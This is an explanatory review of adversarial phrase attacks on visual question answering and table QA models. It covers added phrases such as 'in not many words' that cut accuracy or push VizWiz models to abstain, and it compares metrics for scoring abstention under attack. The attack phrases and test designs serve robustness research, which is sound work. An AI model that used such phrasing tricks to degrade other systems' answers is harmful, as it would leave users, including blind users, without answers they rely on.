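Agrawal and colleagues report that questions in the VQA dataset that begin with "Is the", "Are" or "Does" are typically answered "yes" or "no", and those that begin with "What color" are typically answered with a colour. A network trained on this data would probably learn to use the opening words, since they are a simple and reliable clue to the kind of answer expected.

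Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, showed how a network uses this clue by feeding it questions a few words at a time. For one picture, the network answered "yes" to "How" and "2" to "How many". It still answered "2" to the full question, "How many different directions are the benches facing?", though the right answer was 3. For another picture, it answered "outside" to "Is", "beach" to "Is there" and "yes" to "Is there a". Across the three networks they tested, the answer stopped changing by the middle of the question in 40% to 49% of cases. Deleting question words such as "what" and "how" changed most of the answers, and had a larger effect than deleting any other part of speech.

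A model can even get the type of answer right without the picture. *GQA* (2019), a dataset of questions about real photographs, measures validity, meaning whether an answer is of the kind the question asks for, such as a colour for a colour question. A model given only the questions scored 96.4% on validity, close to the human score of 98.9%, although only 41.1% of its answers were correct. A model given only the images scored 35.8% on validity.

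Manjunatha, Saini and Davis (2018), in *Explicit Bias Discovery in Visual Question Answering Models*, found a similar result on VQA 2.0. Their question-only model gave a plausible answer to 88% of 200 random questions but was right on about 43% of the dataset. For example, it answered "owl" when asked about a bird that was a sparrow.

*Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (2019) provides some further evidence by examining a training method that discourages a network from relying on the wording of the question. With this method, accuracy on questions beginning "what color is the" fell from 47.7% to 21.4%. The paper suggests that the method interferes with learning language cues that carry key information about the answer.

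All of this supports the claim that question words signal the answer type, but there is little direct evidence that the prefixes break the model by signaling the wrong type. Halbe's attributions for the fruit question point to "many" as the cause of the answer "1", but that is a single example from another study.

"In not a lot of words" lowered the score by 25.6 points even though it contains none of the six top-ranked words, which counts against the simple explanation. This may be because "a lot" also suggests a quantity, or because some of the other words rank fairly high too. Replacing "a lot of" with "many" lowered the score by only 3 more points, so "many" itself seems to add little.

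If the explanation is right, the wrong answers to colour questions after "in not many words" should mostly be numbers, while accuracy should barely fall on questions that already begin with "how many". "What is the answer to" should lower accuracy more on yes/no questions than on questions that start with "what". Mudrakarta and colleagues report only overall accuracy for each phrase, which isn't enough to test these predictions. An easy check would be to compute something like GQA's validity, which measures whether an answer is of the right type, with and without the prefix. If validity stayed high while accuracy fell, the network would be giving wrong answers of the right type, which would be evidence against the explanation.

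Another option is to attack a model that predicts the answer type explicitly. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) describes one in which a separate component sorts questions into clusters such as colours, numbers and object names before the model chooses an answer. One could check whether the prefix changes the assigned cluster.

### Replacing the subject of the question

The same fault also makes the network overstable. When Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced the subject of the question with a low-attribution noun, changing "What is the man doing?" to "What is the tweet doing?", for example, 75.6% of the network's correct answers stayed the same. That is the average over ten replacement words, including "copyrights", "mornings" and "jumper".

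It is not obvious what the network should have done instead. Its list of answers came from people describing real pictures, and it was not trained to reject absurd questions. A person who had to answer "What is the tweet doing?" about a photograph of a man surfing might well guess "surfing" too. The replacement words may also be so rare in the training data that the network treats them almost as if they were missing from the sentence.

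Replacing a word is better evidence of overstability when it changes the right answer. In their conference slides, Mudrakarta and colleagues changed "how symmetrical are the white bricks" to "how asymmetrical are the white bricks", and the network still answered "very", which can't be right both times. A large test that swapped words for their opposites, or one object in the picture for another, would give stronger evidence than the 75.6% figure.

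The network still makes some use of nouns. Manjunatha and colleagues searched the answers of the same architecture for regular patterns, and many of those they found combine a generic word with a noun. In one crude pattern, the network answered "100" in 76% of cases when the question contained "how", "many" and "stripe" and the network was attending to a matching part of the picture.

The slides also report that removing a list of about sixty function words, including "is", "are", "there" and "this", lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 52.0%. That drop is about the same as the one from adding "tell me" and far smaller than the one from adding "in not many words".

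### The same method on questions about tables

Mudrakarta and colleagues also attacked Neural Programmer, a network that answers questions about tables from Wikipedia. It turns each question into a four-step program that computes the answer. Each step selects an operation and a column. Because the steps are visible, attributions can show which word triggered which operation. For instance, "not" triggered "next", "last" and "min".

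Phrases built from such triggers worked even better than on images. "In not many words" lowered accuracy from 33.5% to 15.6% as a prefix and to 11.2% as a suffix. Four phrases combined lowered it to 3.3%. The two control phrases, "please answer" and "do you know", lowered it to 27.1% combined, though two phrases give the model fewer chances to fail than four. All six phrases lowered accuracy more as suffixes than as prefixes, so the damage does not depend on changing how the question begins.

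The slides give an example that could easily happen by accident. Asked "Which country won the most medals?", the network took the maximum of the totals column and answered Cuba. Asked "Which country won the most number of medals?", it took the maximum of the bronze column and answered Argentina. This is better evidence of a mechanism than anything in the image experiments, because it shows which step of the program went wrong.

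The order of the table also mattered, and accuracy fell to 23% on a version of the validation set with altered tables. Language models still have this problem. *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that they are more vulnerable to shuffled tables than pipeline systems are. In *The Power of Order* (2026), random reordering lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on one set of table questions from 0.49 to 0.28, and an adversarial order lowered it to 0.20.

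### How far the result carries

The biggest weakness of the image experiment is its size, since it used only six phrases and one network. Mudrakarta and colleagues wrote the phrases by hand and do not report how many others they tried, so the three attacks may be typical of phrases with high-attribution words or the best of a longer list. One successful phrase is enough to show that harmless phrases can break the network, but showing that attributions are a good way to find such phrases takes more evidence. A fair test would have people write phrases with and without seeing the attribution scores, and compare the average damage.

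The network was also not the best of its time, as the leading model scored 66.7% on the same data. Mudrakarta and colleagues chose this network because its results were easy to reproduce. They write that other question-answering models may share the weaknesses. The similar pattern on tables makes this more plausible, but it does not replace testing other VQA models. Halbe tested two such models in 2020, and Shah and colleagues tested vision-language models on modified questions in 2025.

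Mudrakarta and colleagues concede that their attacks "may seem unrealistic", but argue that the attacks expose real weaknesses that affect how people can use a question-answering product, and that it isn't safe for a model to rely too little on the important words of a question. This argument seems right, though limited. A developer who learns that four irrelevant words can halve a model's accuracy has found a weakness in the model, even if no user ever says those words.

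But the reply doesn't address how often users would run into the problem, and in that respect the controls are arguably more worrying than the attacks. Hardly anybody begins a question with "in not a lot of words", but people do say "tell me", which lowers the network's accuracy by 9.8 points, or about a sixth. Mudrakarta and colleagues call the control phrases ineffective, which is fair compared with the attacks, but a developer would hardly accept such a loss because a user phrased a question politely.

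## What happened when the attack was tried on questions from blind people?

Mudrakarta and colleagues attacked questions that crowd workers had typed about photographs they could see. People are more likely to use extra words when they speak a question into a phone. Halbe tried similar phrases on models trained on VizWiz, a dataset of questions spoken by blind people.

### The questions in VizWiz

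VizWiz began as a phone application released in May 2011. Blind users took a photograph, recorded a question about it and got an answer from a crowd worker or another source. Over four years, 11,045 people asked 72,205 questions and agreed to share 48,169 of them anonymously. Gurari and colleagues turned the shared questions into a dataset. Crowd workers transcribed the recordings so that nobody could recognize a voice, and reviewers removed pictures that showed faces, addresses, bank details or similar information. The final dataset, which also excludes questions of fewer than two words, has 31,173 questions.

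The photographers could not check their pictures, so many are blurred, dark or badly framed, and in some a finger covers the lens. Ten crowd workers answered each question. They were told to write "unsuitable image" if the picture was too poor and "unanswerable" if it did not contain the answer. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the ten wrote one or the other.

The median question is five words long, and the most common is "What is this?". Even that question can be ambiguous. *BLaVe-CoT* (Cheng and Ruan, 2025) includes a photograph for which annotators gave two valid answers, "table" and "headphone".

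Other questions sound like ordinary speech. Someone asked "Please can you tell me what this item is?" about a butternut squash. One recording started too late and caught only "oven set to thanks?", while another ran too long: "I want to know what this is. I'm have trouble stopping the recordings." One entry in *VizWiz VQA*, a copy of the data on the platform Hugging Face, has no question. The user just complains about a computer ("Sometimes it does this too"). Some annotators looked at the screen and wrote "check disk", and several others wrote "unanswerable".

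Few questions are badly clipped. In a random sample of 2,500, *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024) found only 53 that were incomplete, such as "Is this?", or that were about the VizWiz service itself. Unusual first words are more common. In VizWiz, 27.88% of questions begin with a word that begins fewer than 5% of all questions, compared with 13.4% in VQA 2.0. Gurari and colleagues partly attribute this to words like "Hi", "Okay" and "Please". The training data in VizWiz therefore contains plenty of polite filler, and a model trained on it might be expected to handle a little more.

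The ten answers to a question often differ. When a user asked "Can you tell me what the error message is on the Windows screen?", four annotators wrote "starting windows", two wrote "no", two wrote "unanswerable" and two wrote variants of "no error". Under consensus accuracy, a model scores 1 for "starting windows" and 0.6 for declining to answer with "unanswerable".

Abstaining also raises a model's score across the dataset. Gurari and colleagues trained Kazemi and Elqursh's network on VizWiz alone and called it Q+I+A (for question, image and attention). It scored 46.9%, while people scored 75%. The network got 80.2% on unanswerable questions but only 27.4% on the largest group, questions whose answer was something other than yes, no or a number. Given the size of each group, about 28 of its 47 points came from the unanswerable questions.

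The wording of a question also helps predict whether it can be answered. A classifier given only the question reached an average precision of 0.49 at identifying unanswerable ones, compared with about 0.3 for random guessing. With only the image it reached 0.64, and with both it reached 0.717. Training on VizWiz may therefore lead a model to base its decision to abstain partly on the wording.

According to CVPR's *Visual Question Answering and Dialog Workshop* (2020), the first VizWiz challenge, in 2018, used a version of the dataset that is now deprecated. That version had 20,000 questions for training, 3,173 for validation and 8,000 for testing. The revised version has 20,523 for training and 4,319 for validation, and LMMs-Lab's *Dataset Card for "VizWiz-VQA"* still lists 8,000 for testing. Halbe used the revised version, so the scores below are not strictly comparable with those from 2018.

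*VizWiz Dataset Browser* (Bhattacharya and Gurari, 2019) lists further annotations that researchers have added: captions, flaws in the image, the skills a question requires, and the reasons its ten answers differ, such as an ambiguous question or an image that lacks the evidence. One could use these labels to check for which kinds of question an added phrase lowers accuracy, but Halbe did not break the results down this way.

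Blind people may ask different questions today than they did in VizWiz. *Say It My Way* (2026) followed eleven blind people who used the app Be My AI. In their diaries, 8.79% of interactions were questions about what an object was, compared with 44% in VizWiz. The paper suggests this is because the app describes each picture before the user asks anything.

### Halbe's experiment

Halbe described the experiment, which used three models, in a workshop paper in July 2020. Halbe computed the attributions on the Counter model with questions from VQA v2, and wrote phrases around the high-scoring words "what", "many", "is", "this" and "how".

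Halbe then tried the phrases on two other models, using VizWiz questions. Pythia v0.3, which had won the 2018 VizWiz challenge, was trained first on VQA v2 and then on VizWiz. Q+I+A was trained only on VizWiz.

Halbe did not use VizWiz at this stage because it is small, but this reason isn't entirely convincing. Computing attributions requires no training, and 20,523 questions averaging 6.7 words contain about 137,000 words. Content-free words are among the most frequent.

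The choice also has a drawback. Only 824 of the 3,000 most frequent answers in VizWiz are among the 3,000 most frequent in VQA 2.0, and the people who built the older datasets generally assumed that the picture contained the answer. The attributions therefore show which words move the Counter model towards answers like "2" or "yes", but reveal little about which words make a VizWiz model abstain, which turned out to be the main effect.

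The table gives all of Halbe's results for added phrases. Each cell shows the accuracy, then the share of questions on which the model abstained, both in percent. A dash means Halbe reports no result.

| Added phrase | Pythia, before the question | Pythia, after it | Q+I+A, before the question | Q+I+A, after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 / 58 | 53 / 58 | 48.8 / – | 48.8 / – |
| "guide me on this" | 47.8 / 74.28 | 49.8 / 69.2 | – | 41.31 / 87.0 |
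| "describe this for me" | – | – | 46.72 / 76.8 | 43.52 / 82.8 |
| "answer this for me" | 46.27 / 82.66 | 48.82 / 75.19 | 45.90 / 79.8 | 43.90 / 89.7 |
| "what is the answer to" | 43.46 / 86.10 | – | 44.72 / 80.6 | – |
| "in not a lot of words" | 44.66 / 85.15 | – | – | – |
| "in not many words" | 42.29 / 91.3 | – | 44.50 / 81.4 | – |
| "answer this for me in not a lot of words" | – | 45.3 / 82.47 | – | 40.1 / 91.13 |
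| "answer this for me in not many words" | – | 42.5 / 88.46 | 42.1 / 81.13 | 38.44 / 94.1 |
| "in not many words what is the answer to" | 38.16 / 97.06 | – | – | – |
| Empty question | 35.43 / – | 35.43 / – | 38.35 / – | 38.35 / – |

All twenty attacks lowered accuracy. The strongest attack on Pythia cut accuracy from 53% to 38.16% and raised abstention from 58% to 97.06%. The strongest attack on Q+I+A cut accuracy from 48.8% to 38.44%, with 94.1% abstention. Halbe does not report how often Q+I+A abstains on unchanged questions, so the paper doesn't show how much of that 94.1% is due to the phrase.

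Both models score fairly well without the question, so including it adds only 17.6 points for Pythia and 10.5 for Q+I+A. The strongest phrases removed 84% of that gain on Pythia and 99% on Q+I+A, even though the full question was still in the input.

A model that answered every question wrongly would score near zero, so the empty-question score is not a lower bound, although Halbe calls it one. The attacked models stay close to the empty-question score because they mostly abstain, and abstaining is correct for more than a quarter of VizWiz questions.

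For the same reason, the drop in accuracy understates how much Pythia's behaviour changed. Abstention rose by 39 points while accuracy fell by 15. If the validation set has about the same share of unanswerable questions as the original dataset, then at least 68% of all questions were ones that most annotators had answered but Pythia abstained on under the strongest prefix. Pythia abstained too often even before the attack, on 58% of unchanged questions, which is twice the share that annotators judged unanswerable.

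The VizWiz models mostly stopped answering, so the two examples that Halbe illustrates are unrepresentative. In them, the model gives wrong answers, "1" for the colour of a fruit and "No" for "what is this?". Halbe attributes the second to the word "answer". Both outputs presumably come from the Counter model.

Abstention may not explain all of Q+I+A's drop in accuracy, though. Putting "answer this for me" in front of "in not many words" lowered its accuracy from 44.5% to 42.1%, while abstention stayed at 81%. The extra loss must come from wrong answers or from abstaining on different questions.

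### Do the attributions explain the damage?

In 2018, the case for attributions rested on control phrases, which contained only low-scoring words and did much less harm. Halbe tested no control phrases, either random or low-scoring, and used one of the weak 2018 controls, "answer this for me", as an attack. It raised Pythia's abstention to 82.66%.

Three prefixes appear in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. Including the question raises accuracy from the empty-question score to the clean score, and the next table shows how much of that gain each prefix removed.

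| Prefix | Kazemi and Elqursh's network on VQA 1.0 | Pythia on VizWiz | Q+I+A on VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| "answer this for me" | 33% | 38% | 28% |
| "in not many words" | 84% | 61% | 41% |
| "what is the answer to" | 86% | 54% | 39% |

On VizWiz, the old control phrase does about as much relative damage as before, but the old attack phrases do much less. They were more than 2.5 times as harmful as the control in Mudrakarta and colleagues' experiment, but only 1.4 to 1.6 times as harmful here. The first and last columns even cover the same architecture, trained differently. The high-attribution phrases still do more damage than the control, so the attributions may well have helped, but most of the phrases' advantage is gone.

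Halbe's own results give some evidence that the choice of words matters. The prefixes "Guide me on this", "answer this for me" and "in not many words" raised Pythia's abstention to 74%, 83% and 91% respectively, and length can't explain the differences because all three have four words.

Halbe also came close to testing the effect of the word "many", by comparing "in not many words" with "in not a lot of words" under the same conditions three times: once alone before the question on Pythia, and once on each model after the question, following "answer this for me". The version with "many" lowered accuracy by 2.4, 2.8 and 1.7 points more, although it is two words shorter. In 2018 the gap was 3 points. With 4,319 questions, the standard error of a single accuracy figure is at most about 0.8 points, so any one of these gaps could be partly noise, but all four are in the same direction.

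However, "in not a lot of words" contains none of Halbe's five high-attribution words, and it still raised Pythia's abstention from 58% to 85%. It did more harm than "guide me on this" and "answer this for me", which both contain "this". So "many" seems to make an effective phrase slightly more effective, but most of the effect seems to come from something else.

The cause might simply be unfamiliar wording, if a VizWiz model abstains whenever a question is phrased in a way it has rarely seen. A good control would be "can you tell me", which real VizWiz users say and which adds no content. If it left Pythia's abstention near 58% while "guide me on this" raised it to 74%, unfamiliarity would look like a good explanation. Another control would be four random words. If they did as much harm as "in not many words", the attributions would have contributed nothing to the attack.

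The headline figures also come from long additions. "In not many words what is the answer to" has nine words, while the median VizWiz question has five, so the attack makes up most of the input. Length could also cause a purely technical problem, because the network of Kazemi and Elqursh originally cut questions off at fifteen words. If a model keeps that limit, a nine-word prefix removes the end of every question longer than six words, perhaps including the noun the user was asking about. Halbe does not mention the limits of the two models. The four-word prefixes are safer evidence, because at least three quarters of VizWiz questions have seven words or fewer and would still fit within fifteen.

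### Before or after the question

Halbe writes that prefixes are more effective than suffixes because a prefix can put important words like "what" and "how" at the start of the question. Prefixes did more harm to Pythia in both direct comparisons. "Guide me on this" lowered its score by 2.0 points more when placed before the question than after it, and "answer this for me" lowered it by 2.6 points more.

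On Q+I+A, by contrast, the phrases did more harm after the question than before it. The difference was 3.2 points for "describe this for me", 2.0 points for "answer this for me", and 3.7 points for the combination of "answer this for me" and "in not many words". Halbe's general statement therefore holds for only one of the two models.

The explanation is untested even for Pythia. None of the phrases that Halbe tried both before and after the question begins with "what" or "how". "What is the answer to" begins with "what", but it makes no sense after a question, and Halbe tried it only as a prefix.

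The reversal may occur because Q+I+A reads the question word by word and passes on only its final state, which the words of a suffix are the last to change. The phrases that Mudrakarta and colleagues tried on questions about tables also did more harm as suffixes. But this explanation is speculative, and Halbe seems to have tested only one trained copy of each model, so the difference might disappear if the models were retrained.

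### The tests that Pythia seemed to pass

Halbe also ran three side tests and concluded that Pythia is robust in other respects. The results are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because the model abstains so often anyway.

In the word-substitution test, Halbe replaced words in the question with low-attribution words that changed its meaning. The model then answered "unanswerable" "in most cases", and Halbe concludes that it does not rely too much on the image. This result looks much better than that of the 2018 network, which kept 75.6% of its correct answers when the subject of the question changed. But Halbe gives no figure, and 58% would already count as "most cases". If the model had already abstained on the original question, abstaining again did not change its output. The test would be more informative if it covered only questions that the model had originally answered.

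The second test follows the input reduction method of Feng and colleagues, which removes the least important words first. With about half of the words removed, Pythia's accuracy was close to 46%, and it abstained on 72% of the questions. Halbe considers this fairly robust because a model should abstain when too little of the question is left.

Adding the prefix "guide me on this" to a complete question made Pythia abstain on 74% of the questions, and adding "answer this for me" made it abstain on 83%. Oddly, both rates are higher than the 72% that resulted from deleting half of the question. It is also unclear whether 72% is a good result. If "what color is this shirt" shrinks to "color shirt", most people could still answer, so abstaining would be a mistake. The reduced questions would have to be shown to people to find out how many are still answerable.

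For the third test, Halbe listed a few objects that occur in the training set but not in the questions, answers or captions of the validation set. Halbe then asked Pythia about these objects using validation pictures, for example "which country's flag is this?" for a picture with no flag. Pythia correctly abstained in over 90% of cases.

However, Pythia also abstained on 91.3% of sensible questions that had "in not many words" in front of them. A model that abstains whenever a question is worded a little unusually would do equally well on the absurd questions, without checking the picture for a flag. Pythia would deserve credit for checking if it answered the same question about pictures that do show a flag and abstained on the others. The validation set doesn't allow this comparison, because Halbe chose only objects that never appear in it.

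### Attempts to repeat the experiment

There seems to be no direct replication of Halbe's study. In the closest later work, Shah and colleagues added modifiers to questions for vision-language models and found that accuracy generally fell. But they did not use VizWiz, and their modifiers, unlike "answer this for me", add a detail about the picture.

*Evaluating VQA in Vision Language Models using Cooperative Principles* (2026) uses the same kind of addition but, unlike Halbe's study, includes a human check. For example, an AI model changed "Are the cat's eyes open?" to "Are the gray cat's eyes open?", and crowd workers judged whether the new detail was suitable and corrected it if not. A similar check would show whether people still understand a question the same way when "in not many words what is the answer to" is added.

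Repeating Halbe's experiment would take little work today, because LMMs-Lab distributes the 4,319 validation questions in a format meant for one-click evaluation of multimodal models. A researcher would only have to add the phrases and a few controls. They could also test other languages, since *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) has a multilingual version of VizWiz. The repeat would need to record every model's abstention rate on unchanged questions and separate the answerable questions from the rest.

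## How should damage be measured when the model may decline to answer?

Consensus accuracy treats "unanswerable" like any other answer, and any answer that at least four of the ten annotators gave earns full credit. If six annotators write "banana" and four write "unanswerable", both answers score 1. If an added phrase then makes the model switch from "banana" to "unanswerable", the user loses a correct answer but the model's accuracy stays the same.

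Real questions split like this too. When a user in *VizWiz VQA* asked "Can you tell me what this is a picture of?", four annotators wrote "computer screen" and four wrote "unanswerable". The opposite switch can also be free. Another user asked whether a menu had any local Seattle beers, and six annotators wrote "unanswerable" and four wrote "no". A model that stops abstaining and says "no" keeps its full point. (The user's question began "Can you tell me", so some of those four may have meant that they couldn't.)

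Partial credit adds to the problem. For 47 of the first hundred questions in that copy of the data, fewer than five annotators wrote "unanswerable", so those questions would normally count as answerable. A model that abstained on all 47 would still earn about half a point per question.

### Why accuracy stops falling

A model that always answers "unanswerable" gets at least the share of questions that really are unanswerable, and this sets a floor for any attack that works by forcing abstention. The share depends on the version of the dataset and the rule for counting. Gurari and colleagues give 28.63% when at least half of the annotators must say so, but 34.6% when they sort questions by answer type. For the revised validation set, which Halbe used, *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026) counts 1,382 unanswerable questions out of 4,319,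 or 32%. (With that share, Halbe's strongest prefix made Pythia abstain needlessly on at least 65% of all questions, not 68%.)

Partial credit raises the floor above 32%. Under Halbe's strongest attack, Pythia abstained on 97.06% of questions and had 38.16% accuracy, which gives a rough estimate of the floor. The questions it still answered can have added at most 2.94 points, so at least 35.2 points came from abstentions. Abstaining on every question would therefore have scored between 35.2% and 41.1%.

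Near that level, a stronger push towards abstention hardly lowers accuracy because the model has few answers left to lose. Accuracy therefore can't show whether one phrase silences a model more than another does.

### Measures that separate the effects

The simplest measure is the share of answers that changed, which needs no labels but doesn't show whether the changes did harm. *HalluPrism* (Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty, 2026) therefore splits them into a break rate (the share of right answers that became wrong) and a fix rate (the share of wrong answers that became right). On a test of spatial relations, adding a generic reasoning prompt lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL from 87.4% to 76.2%. This net drop of 11.2 points understates the instability, because the prompt broke 15.5% of the right answers, or 13.5 points, and must also have fixed about 2.3 points' worth of wrong ones.

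The abstention rate shows how often a model declines to answer, and two further measures show whether it declines on the right questions:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{supported abstentions}}{\text{all abstentions}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{supported abstentions}}{\text{unanswerable questions}}.$$

Pushing a model to abstain more often usually lowers the precision of its abstentions, while suppressing abstention lowers recall. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* reports abstention precision and recall for 600 VizWiz questions, 38% of them unanswerable. Gemini abstained on 7% of the questions, with a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.14. When given a detailed instruction about when to abstain, it abstained on 30%, and precision fell to 0.65 while recall rose to 0.51.

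Human experts who answered the same questions reached a precision of only 0.68 and a recall of 0.57, because they often disagreed with the crowd workers about what the picture shows. A recall of 1 is therefore not a sensible target, and the damage from an attack is better measured by how much the model's precision and recall change from their values on the unchanged questions.

Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, combine answers and abstentions in a single score called effective reliability. For one question it is

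$$\Phi_c = \begin{cases} q & \text{if the model answers and } q > 0,\\ -c & \text{if the model answers and } q = 0,\\ 0 & \text{if the model abstains,}\end{cases}$$

where $q$ is the consensus score of the answer and $c$ is the cost of a wrong answer. The score for a dataset is the average over its questions. If a model abstains exactly where its answer would have been wrong, its effective reliability equals its ordinary accuracy.

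Effective reliability gives no credit for recognizing that a photograph lacks the answer. Decision utility does. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Contrast*, devised it to test instruction-preserving decoding, a way of generating answers that keeps the effect of an instruction to abstain. On VizWiz it is

$$\mathrm{DU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[(1-a_i)\,q_i + a_i u_i\big],$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if the model abstains and $u_i$ is 1 if the question has the label "unanswerable". Wrong answers and unsupported abstentions both score 0.

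Decision utility solves the banana problem. Six of the ten annotators gave a real answer, so the question counts as answerable, and switching from "banana" to "unanswerable" lowers the score by a full point. That penalty may be too strict, since the other four annotators declined to answer. Decision utility doesn't solve the Seattle problem, because "no" still earns its consensus score of 1 even though the question counts as unanswerable.

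### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a test has 100 questions, of which 28 are unanswerable. Each answer is either right or wrong, and any answer to an unanswerable question is wrong. Without an attack, the model abstains on 40 questions, 24 of which are unanswerable. It gets 45 of the others right and 15 wrong. One added phrase makes it abstain almost every time, and a different phrase makes it answer every question.

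| | No attack | Phrase that forces abstention | Phrase that suppresses abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstentions (supported) | 40 (24) | 97 (28) | 0 |
| Right answers | 45 | 1 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 2 | 50 |
| Outputs changed | – | at least 57 | at least 40 |
| Abstention precision | 0.60 | 0.29 | undefined |
| Abstention recall | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Decision utility | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
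| Effective reliability, $c = 1$ | 0.30 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Effective reliability, $c = 10$ | −1.05 | −0.19 | −4.50 |

Forced abstention raises recall from 0.86 to 1, so recall alone would make it look like an improvement. Suppressed abstention adds 5 right answers but also 35 wrong ones, so counting only the right answers would make it look like an improvement too.

Forced abstention does clearly more damage than the other attack when measured by decision utility, but the two do almost equal damage when measured by effective reliability at $c = 1$. Decision utility treats a wrong answer as no worse than a needless abstention, so it gives a higher score to the model that answers every question and gets half of them wrong. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

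### What a wrong answer costs

Effective reliability is $0.45 - 0.15c$ without an attack, $0.01 - 0.02c$ under forced abstention and $0.50 - 0.50c$ under suppressed abstention. The two attacks score equally at $c \approx 1.02$. Forced abstention looks much worse at $c = 0.5$ (0 against 0.25) and much milder at $c = 10$ (−0.19 against −4.50). If a paper reports only one value of $c$, that choice largely determines which attack looks worse.

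One way to choose $c$ is to decide how sure the model should be before it answers. If an answer is right with probability $p$, answering beats abstaining when $p > c/(1+c)$. This threshold is 50% for $c = 1$, 91% for $c = 10$ and 99% for $c = 100$. A 50% threshold might be acceptable for the colour of a shirt, but it would not be for "What type of pills are these?", a real VizWiz question.

When $c$ exceeds about 3.4, the model in the example scores better under forced abstention than without any attack. In a sense this is correct, because the model should answer fewer questions if wrong answers are penalized that heavily. But the added phrase then raises the score even though it leaves the user with almost no answers.

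The same thing can happen with real models. Zhang and colleagues tested current models on 512 VizWiz questions, 166 of them unanswerable. The five models reported in detail rarely abstained when the prompt didn't mention abstaining, with a recall of 11% to 25%. Their effective reliability at $c = 1$ ranged from −45.7% to −6.6%, so a phrase that made them abstain on every question would raise all five scores to 0.

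Decision utility also has a baseline above zero, because a model that always abstains gets credit for every unanswerable question. On these 512 questions, that baseline is 32.4%. InternVL3.5 scored 27.9%, so making it always abstain would appear to improve it, while MiniCPM-V2.6, which scored 32.7%, would lose only 0.3 points. A study should therefore report the score for constant abstention next to its results, whichever measure it uses.

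A better test would first adapt the model to the chosen penalty for a wrong answer. Whitehead and colleagues did this for several models on VQA v2, including a version of Pythia. They trained a small extra network to estimate each answer's accuracy, and let the model answer only if the estimate exceeded a threshold. They used a validation set to choose a separate threshold for each penalty.

| Cost $c$ | Pythia answering everything | Pythia with the trained selector | Share of questions answered |
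|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0% | 47.5% | 73.5% |
| 10 | −212.0% | 17.0% | 30.2% |
| 100 | −2,701.3% | 3.8% | 8.2% |

With the selector, Pythia scores above 0 at every penalty for wrong answers, so forcing it to abstain would lower its score. To measure an attack this way, one would set the threshold on unchanged questions and keep it fixed when adding the phrase. Choosing a new threshold after adding the phrase might undo part of the damage and make the attack look weaker than it is.

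High penalties also magnify errors in the labels. An answer that only one annotator gave scores 0.3, but a synonym that no annotator wrote loses the full $c$. Whitehead and colleagues checked the penalized answers by hand for $c = 100$ and found that the vast majority were wrong. Correcting the rest changed the scores slightly but not the ranking of the models. A study of added phrases would need to repeat this check, since a phrase may change how a model words its answers.

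### Which replies count as abstentions?

Abstentions are easy to count when a classifier has "unanswerable" as one of its possible answers. Vision-language models often hedge instead. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* quotes a reply saying that an object might be a jar of pasta sauce, based on its colour, but that the text isn't legible enough to identify the product.

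That study counts a reply as an abstention if at least one sentence expresses a failure to answer, so the pasta sauce reply is an abstention. Zhang and colleagues do the opposite for their questions about photographs of food, counting a reply that expresses doubt but still names a dish as an answer. The choice of rule affects many replies. For unanswerable questions, 64% of GPT-4V's replies contained an answer and 59% contained a statement of failure, so at least 23% contained both.

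This matters for attacks because a phrase like "in not many words" may only shorten the reply. If the model drops the sentence about the illegible label and keeps the guess, the abstention rate falls if guesses with such a caveat count as abstentions, and stays the same if they count as answers. Neither rule is obviously right, but whoever classifies the replies should apply the same one throughout, without knowing which questions had a phrase added. Zhang and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, annotate the replies. Such a model can classify a reply using only its text and the original question, without seeing the added words.

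### Average and worst case

Most studies try several phrases, and there are three common ways to summarize the results. A study can average the score over all phrases, report the score for the lowest-scoring phrase, or take each question's lowest score across the phrases, as Mudrakarta and colleagues did. For their three attack phrases, these methods give scores of 33.2%, 31.7% and 19%, respectively.

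The average suits ordinary use, where people phrase things in various ways without trying to cause errors, though it should give common phrases more weight. The lowest score for a single phrase measures accuracy when an attacker puts the same words in front of every question, and the worst case per question measures it when the attacker can pick the most damaging phrase for each one. The worst case per question can also serve as a guarantee, since accuracy on the tested questions will not fall below it whichever of the tested phrases the user says.

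The average score can be far higher than the worst-case score when some phrases force abstention and others suppress it. In the example with 100 questions, the average decision utility of the two phrases is 0.395. The model fails on all but one of the 72 answerable questions when given the phrase that forces abstention, and on all 28 unanswerable ones when given the other phrase. It is therefore dependable on at most one question, and its worst-case score is at most 0.01.

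*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) argues for reporting the worst case as a lower bound on performance. Llama-2-70B-chat, a text-only model, scored 9.38% on the worst wordings of a set of queries and 45.48 points more on the best. The study found no way to identify the worst wording in advance, so an evaluator has to run them all. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, compared 20 language models on 39 tasks and recommend different summaries of performance for different purposes, such as comparing models or building a product on one of them. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026), a study of models that locate objects from a description, advises reporting the variance across several wordings, because the score from the best wording alone overstates real performance.

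Testing more phrases can lower a worst-case score but never raise it. Suppose each phrase, however innocent, spoils 5% of the right answers independently of the others. Three phrases then spoil 14% in the worst case, and ten spoil 40%. A worst-case score therefore means little without the number of phrases tested, and a comparison between attack phrases and controls is fair only if both sets are the same size.

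### What a fair test needs

The control phrases should also match the attack phrases in position and length, preferably counted in tokens. If each attack phrase has a control that differs only in the suspect word, such as "in not long words" for "in not many words", the difference between their scores is the damage due to that word. The difference between the scores for the control and the unchanged question is the effect of adding any phrase of that length.

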